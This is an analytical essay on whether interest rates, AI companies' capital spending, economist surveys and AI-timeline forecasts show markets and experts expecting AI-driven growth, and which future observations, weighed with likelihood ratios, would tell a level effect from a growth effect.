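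A rate of 2.7 percent also rules out less than it seems to. A bond's price averages over the possible futures, and the futures in which people are poor count most, because an extra dollar is worth most there. Suppose growth will otherwise be 2 percent a year, and investors assign some probability to much faster growth for the whole thirty years. The 30-year rate would then rise by these amounts, by the author's own calculation with curvature at 1:

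| Probability of faster growth | Growth of 7% a year | Growth of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 100% | 5 points | 28 points |

If investors were nearly certain that AI would raise annual growth by several percentage points, long-term interest rates would probably be higher than they are today. But current rates are compatible with investors seeing a one-in-ten chance of explosive growth, because a chance of that size would move the 30-year rate by less than other factors have moved it since 2022.

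### How bond yields react to new AI models

Researchers can avoid having to interpret the level of interest rates by looking at how rates change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tracks US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth.

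Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this was luck by measuring yield changes around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the actual declines were larger than chance would usually produce (p-value of about 0.04 after correcting for the number of bonds tested). In a window of 30 days on either side, the result was not significant (p-value of 0.13).

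They also sorted the releases by how the median forecast for the arrival of general AI changed on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The forecast date moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group, where it was significant in both windows. In an earlier version of the study, which used only releases from 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi found the same negative response. The response to the 2025 releases was also negative.

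Taken literally, the result implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year in a simple model with curvature at 2. Over all 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points, which would erase most of normal growth. In the same model, the result could instead mean that each release cut the annual probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and doubt the model's assumptions. They conclude only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the prices of assets that have no direct connection to AI.

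In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (2026), Christensen and Rudebusch study the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Economists have mostly attributed the rise to growing public debt and AI. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in this rate over three-day windows around fiscal news, AI releases, and Federal Reserve meetings. Fiscal news accounted for about a fifth of the rise. AI releases lowered the rate by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, and Federal Reserve meetings explained none of the increase. The researchers call the rise a puzzle.

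Their AI result does not independently confirm Andrews and Farboodi's, because it uses the same method of dating AI news. Three-day windows would also miss expectations that build slowly, as companies find out what the models can do. And even if AI had caused the whole increase, a rate for years 5 to 10 is the same on paths A and B.

### Why good news about AI might lower rates

The equation assumes that everyone shares in growth. If the gains go mostly to people who own AI companies, the households that buy government bonds may expect to be no richer, or even poorer, and so will save more. Caleb Maresca of New York University models this case in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In a related explanation, the gains go to wealthy people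 who save most of their extra income, and their savings push rates down.

Some evidence fits the view that bond buyers expect to lose out from AI. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the economist Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open models probably spread the gains more widely, which could explain the difference. But the pattern could have other causes, and nobody has tested this view directly.

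Public debt could push interest rates in either direction. More borrowing raises rates, but faster growth would make US government debt easier to repay, so good news about AI might make the bonds safer and lower their yields. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases, but it mostly did not.

Yields may also have fallen because people became less certain about their future income and saved more as a precaution, but in Andrews and Farboodi's model this accounts for very little of the fall. Inflation is a smaller problem for interpreting the fall, because yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. Yields on ordinary bonds fell somewhat more at long maturities, perhaps because investors expected AI to hold prices down.

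Interest rates may fall even when investors expect much faster growth. This considerably weakens Chow and colleagues' argument, because a low long-term rate does not necessarily mean that markets expect ordinary growth.

### What AI companies' spending implies

Investment is another measure of expectations, because companies lose money if they build too much. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on equipment and buildings in 2022 and about $380 billion in 2025. Forecasts put the total at $755 billion for 2026 and about $1,090 billion for 2027. Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI equipment must have become for this spending to break even.

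They treat the $155 billion of 2022 as normal replacement. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned about $620 billion of it. In their model, the amount worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity is multiplied by *m*, companies must build up to *m* times the old stock and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, so:

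2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + *m* − 1 + 0.75 × *m*)

This gives *m* ≈ 2.7. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030:

| Further jumps | Assumed probability | Gain in GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | AI investment per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
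| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The 5 percent gain follows from the companies' spending plans. It is a level effect that adds about 0.8 points of growth a year over seven years. The larger gains depend on the 50 percent figure, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* sensibly treats the 5 percent case as the most useful for decisions.

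Wachter and Wachter's main estimate, long-term growth of about 7 percent a year, is a growth-rate effect inferred from the stock market. Investors in American shares receive dividends of about 1 percent a year, so if they require a return of 8 percent, dividends must grow by about 7 percent a year. For the AI sector to grow that fast, it must have a 4 percent chance each year, indefinitely, of another 2.7-fold jump. The whole economy would approach 7 percent growth only as AI came to dominate it. In 44 percent of their simulations, no further jump occurs between 2030 and 2050.

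The 7 percent figure is fragile because it attributes the entire stock market's expected dividend growth to AI and leaves out share buybacks. If total payouts, including buybacks, were 3 percent of share prices, the same calculation would give 5 percent growth.

The 2.7-fold jump is more robust, but it measures what managers believe. They could be wrong, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Each company may also be spending as if it will win the market, which they cannot all do. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company separately, the implied jump ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. The 2.7-fold estimate would be higher if it counted smaller data-centre companies or excluded Amazon's warehouses from the 2022 baseline, and lower if it allowed for any spending in anticipation of future jumps.

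Investment should eventually help to show whether AI brings a single jump or a long series of gains. After a single jump, companies would need to invest only $441 billion a year to maintain their equipment, well below the forecast for 2026. If they kept investing far more than that into the 2030s, it would mean they expected further gains. Current spending can't yet distinguish the two scenarios, because investment would surge at the start of either one.

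Building on this scale should also push up interest rates as companies compete for funds, whether AI raises the level of output or its growth rate. So far the pressure seems modest. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates* reports that spending by these five companies could reach a fifth of private investment by 2027, but that AI has not yet changed the path of total investment much.

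### Whether the markets are wrong

Share prices and bond yields appear to imply different growth rates. Wachter and Wachter infer 7 percent growth from share prices in the same month that the 30-year real rate was compatible with less than 2 percent. Their model reconciles the two through rare jumps. When AI makes up the whole economy, the possibility of jumps adds about 2.6 percentage points a year to average consumption growth. If investors are fairly cautious, it raises the safe rate by only half a point, because bond buyers care most about the years without a jump.

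High share prices need not imply fast growth for most people either. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board paper whose main text was written by AI agents, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI. In the model, even a 1 percent annual chance of such a loss makes AI shares about twice as expensive, relative to their dividends, as other shares.

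The simpler explanation is that one or both markets are mispriced. Investors who know that bond prices imply too little growth could correct them by betting on higher interest rates, but the trade is unattractive. It could lose money for years before AI arrives, and it pays off when the investor would already be rich or, if the fears of extinction are right, would not be alive to spend the money. Professional forecasters were also years late in recognising the productivity boom of the 1990s, and bond investors rely on much of the same data.

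It is harder to object that investors simply ignore AI, because Andrews and Farboodi find that they react to it within weeks. But the reaction is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' equation predicts for faster growth. Until economists can explain why, neither a further fall in long-term rates nor a rise would be good evidence about whether there is a growth effect.

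## What observations should change forecasts of transformative AI

As of late 2026, some forecasters expect AI to add a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth, and others expect it to outperform top human experts within about a year. Most economists base their forecasts on how slowly past technologies spread, while the forecasters who predict the earliest dates rely on the pace of AI research. The same news therefore changes the two groups' forecasts by different amounts, but ordinary growth figures should change either group's forecasts very little.

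### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, and 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents gave their overall forecasts, then new ones on the assumption that AI progress by 2030 turned out slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. These are the median forecasts of annual GDP growth:

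| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |

These economists were slightly more optimistic than most official and private forecasters, who expected growth of about 2 percent for the late 2020s. They gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Even in that scenario, no group's median came near explosive growth, although the economists' combined forecasts implied a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4 percent by 2050.

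The surveyed economists' forecasts for output per hour help more in distinguishing level effects from growth effects. They expected output per hour to grow 2.0 percent a year in 2030 and 2.5 percent in 2050, or 3.2 and 4.0 percent with rapid AI progress. In the Penn Wharton projection, AI's boost to growth peaks in 2032 and then fades, but these economists expect faster growth in 2050 than in 2030. That could be a growth effect or a level effect that spreads very slowly, and the survey had no question to distinguish the two. The written explanations fit slow spreading better, because those who explained why powerful AI would raise growth only modestly most often pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity.

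About 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues invited finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Two of the participating economists came from the sample of especially well-known economists. Reweighting the economists by experience and region changed the results little, but it cannot correct for a special interest in AI among participants.

Task-based estimates of AI's economic effect differ mainly because of their inputs. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Acemoglu uses the same formula as Aghion and Bunel but gets a very different result because his inputs differ. Evidence that firms profitably use AI for many more tasks would change Acemoglu's forecast substantially, but a more capable model that few firms used would not.

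*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year.

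*AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that 54 percent of the 94 economists in an October 2026 Financial Times survey expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significant growth and productivity from AI within ten years. A one-time gain spread over the decade would fit that answer as well as a permanent rise in the growth rate would.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

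The AI Futures Project forecasts what AI will be able to do, and it revised its dates repeatedly during 2026. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75 percent. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would lay off all its human software engineers before giving it up.

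The August update changed the forecasts little, but the November update changed them drastically. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

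The biggest reason was the 1.7-fold speed-up that they inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Under the fastest version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. The 1.7 figure is rough, since METR's range for the overall speed-up would put AI's contribution anywhere between 1.2 and 2.4.

Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave mid or late 2027, and extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027. Extending workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. The methods agree fairly well, but the automation figures and METR's assessment both come from one company, so errors in its records could affect more than one estimate.

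None of these methods uses GDP. Within the project, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) comes closest to using economic data, with the revenue of AI companies as one way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive.

Other forecasters revised their forecasts in the same weeks. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their dates in response to METR, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also notes that there are many sceptics. Revisions that all respond to one report amount to one piece of evidence.

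### Why the same news moves the groups differently

Karger and colleagues tested whether economists disagree about growth because they expect different levels of AI capability or because they expect equally capable AI to have different economic effects. Disagreement about economic effects mattered more. Cunningham had compared published forecasts and concluded the opposite, that they differed mainly because forecasters expected different levels of AI capability.

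The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The models in Cunningham's comparison assume very different amounts of automation. Acemoglu assumes AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. In GATE, a 2025 model from the research group Epoch, AI automates most tasks within two decades and world output grows by 30 percent a year by 2035. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally predict growth like that for the United States over the next ten years. Karger and colleagues described the same AI to everyone, and large differences remained, but respondents may still have pictured different things.

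An economist with the survey's median views who became certain of rapid AI progress would raise their growth forecast for the late 2020s from 2.5 to 3.3 percent. A forecaster who expects automated research to speed up further research would take the same news as the start of explosive growth. Better models alone are therefore unlikely to resolve this disagreement, but evidence about how AI's abilities turn into output could.

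In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against. The bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. At those odds, both sides break even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. The fast-growth side may need a higher chance to make the bet worthwhile, because its winnings would arrive when everyone was already much richer.

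### How far a growth figure should move a forecast

A regime-switching model multiplies the odds of high growth by how much likelier each new figure is in the high state than in the low one. That multiplier is a likelihood ratio, and forecasters can use one to weigh any two hypotheses about growth. For an average growth rate with normally distributed errors, the ratio in favour of rate *a* over rate *b* is:

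exp[((observed − *b*)² − (observed − *a*)²) / (2 × standard error²)]

The following example is the author's own calculation. Suppose output per hour grows by an average of 2.4 percent a year over four years, with a standard error of 1 percentage point.

The likelihood ratio is exp(0.4), or about 1.5 to 1, in favour of growth having risen to 2.5 percent rather than stayed at 1.5 percent. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand would now give the rise a 60 percent chance.

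A ten-year level effect and a permanent growth effect, both at 2.5 percent, predict the same growth over the first four years. Four years of data therefore give a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and leave the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged.

The data are about 29 times as likely under 2.5 percent growth as under 5 percent growth, so a forecaster who had given the 5 percent path a 10 percent chance would cut that to 0.4 percent.

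The standard error changes two of these results enormously and the other not at all:

| Standard error | What would produce it | Rise to 2.5% against no change | Level effect against growth effect | 2.5% against 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | One year of data, postwar noise | 1.1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 1 point | Four years, postwar noise | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 29 to 1 |
| 0.5 points | Four years, half the postwar noise | 5 to 1 | 1 to 1 | About 730,000 to 1 |

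The 730,000 figure can't be taken literally because it assumes that extreme errors are as rare as a bell curve implies and that the official figures have no bias. If uncounted investment alone held measured growth on the fast path down to 4.2 percent, the 29 to 1 ratio would fall to 5 to 1.

The same arithmetic applies to research speed-ups. Lifland and colleagues' model gives a 4 percent chance that the speed-up is 1.7 or more. Suppose a forecaster starts from that chance and thinks METR's finding is four times as likely if the speed-up is that large than if it is smaller. The chance then rises only to about 14 percent. To expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the forecaster must either trust METR much more than that or distrust the model. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model had been wrong and looked for the reason, but reached no firm answer. The main question about the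 November forecast is therefore how much to trust METR's estimate, for which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence.

### The observations that would separate the cases

The table ranks six observations by how well they distinguish the cases, especially a level effect from a growth effect. The growth rates follow the worked example, and the dates are the author's estimates.

| Observation | No effect | Level effect | Growth effect | Explosive growth | Earliest useful date |
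|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour after AI adoption saturates | About 1.5% | Falls back to 1.5% | Stays near 2.5% | Still rising | Mid-2030s |
| Gains from successive waves of AI | None in finished output | Shrink, then stop | Keep coming at a similar size | Get bigger and closer together | 2028–29 |
| Research productivity across fields | Keeps falling | Jumps once, then falls again | Stops falling, or falls more slowly, for decades | Rises ever faster | 2028 in AI research, 2030s elsewhere |
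| TFP growth outside AI-producing industries | Unchanged | Higher for a decade or so | Higher for good | Keeps climbing | About 2030 |
| Growth faster than in any past boom | No | Only if a large gain spreads fast | Only if the effect is several points | Yes, and accelerating | 2028–30 |
| Capital's share of income and long-term real interest rates rising together | No common pattern | Both rise, then stop | Rates rise; the share may not | Both climb steeply | About 2030 |

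**Growth after saturation.** This is the only observation in the table that directly tests whether faster growth is permanent. If growth stayed at 2.5 percent for another four years after adoption was complete, that would favour a growth effect over a finished level effect by about 7 to 1 with half the postwar noise, but by only 1.6 to 1 with the full noise. When the test becomes possible depends on how quickly people take up AI. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect generative AI to assist 10 percent of American working hours in 2030 and 40 percent in 2050. If they are right, adoption will still be rising in the middle of the century, and the test will have to wait at least until then.

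Researchers could repeat the event studies of coding tools with each new generation of models and in more occupations. They would have to count finished products or sales, because Demirer and colleagues found that most of the extra code never became released software. Equal gains in finished output over three or four generations would be good evidence that AI keeps adding to growth. Shrinking gains would suggest that the remaining human work was limiting output.

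AI companies' own records could provide the earliest evidence of a rise in research productivity, but a rise confined to AI research would be weak evidence about the rest of the economy. Research productivity would also have to rise in slower fields such as drug discovery.

Faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP) outside AI-producing industries would show that AI's customers were gaining as well as its makers, but not whether the effect was temporary or permanent. TFP growth outside the computer industry doubled in the late 1990s, and the boom still ended.

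**Growth faster than any past boom.** Output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. In his paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson notes that nobody has observed a technology adding 5 to 10 points a year to a whole economy's productivity growth, as some enthusiasts expect of AI. Several years above 5 percent would therefore be strong evidence against an ordinary technology boom. *zeshen's shortform* quotes a wager by the writer Freddie deBoer. He wins only if American productivity growth stays at or below 8 percent in every year and 20 percent over three years, up to February 2029, and several other conditions hold. If he lost on productivity, that would show something extraordinary had happened, but not that it would last. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the level effect alone of automating half of all tasks in a decade might be large enough to decide Moll's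 bet.

**Capital's share and interest rates.** Stanford's tracker follows both, and economists can check them every few months. They come last because each moves for many reasons unrelated to AI, and real rates might fall during an AI boom. A rise in both is more informative than a rise in only one, since a fall in workers' bargaining power can raise capital's share but gives investors no reason to expect faster growth.

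### If growth has not accelerated by 2030

Suppose output per hour is still growing by 2.4 percent a year at the end of 2030. By then, people could already have judged the AI Futures Project's forecasts by whether AI companies still needed human researchers. If superhuman AI researchers had not arrived, the growth figures would add little evidence against those forecasts. If they had arrived two or three years earlier and growth had not changed, that would strongly support the view that scarce human tasks hold back output. Economists would have less to revise, because even with rapid AI progress, those in Karger and colleagues' survey put a one-in-ten chance on GDP growth of 1.2 percent or less in the late 2020s.

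How much a flat growth record would count against explosive growth depends on the speed of the explosion. If growth had started rising by 0.8 points a year in 2027, as in the accelerating scenario described earlier, it would have averaged about 4.1 percent over the four years. Observed average growth of 2.4 percent would favour steady growth of 2.5 percent over that path by about 4 to 1 with postwar noise, and by about 240 to 1 with half as much noise. Jones and Tonetti's slow explosion adds only about 0.3 points a year at first, so the same data would barely count against it, with a ratio of 1.2 to 1 under postwar noise.

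A flat record also shifts probability towards later dates. A forecaster might give a 20 percent chance that growth first reaches 15 percent between 2027 and 2033, spread evenly over the seven years, and a 30 percent chance that it does so later. If growth has stayed near 2 percent through 2030, renormalising alone cuts the 20 percent to about 10 and raises the 30 to about 34. The near-term chance should fall further than that, because growth would have to jump to 15 percent within three years. The later chance should rise only if the forecaster still trusts the reasoning behind it.

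A recession could make these observations harder to interpret. According to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), macroeconomists polled for December 2026 mostly expected the next American recession in 2029 or later, and thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause. Such a collapse would lower growth just when forecasters wanted clear data. It would show that investors had lost confidence, but it would be weaker evidence that the gains from AI had ended. Technology investment slumped after 2000, yet the productivity boom that computers had started continued until about 2004.
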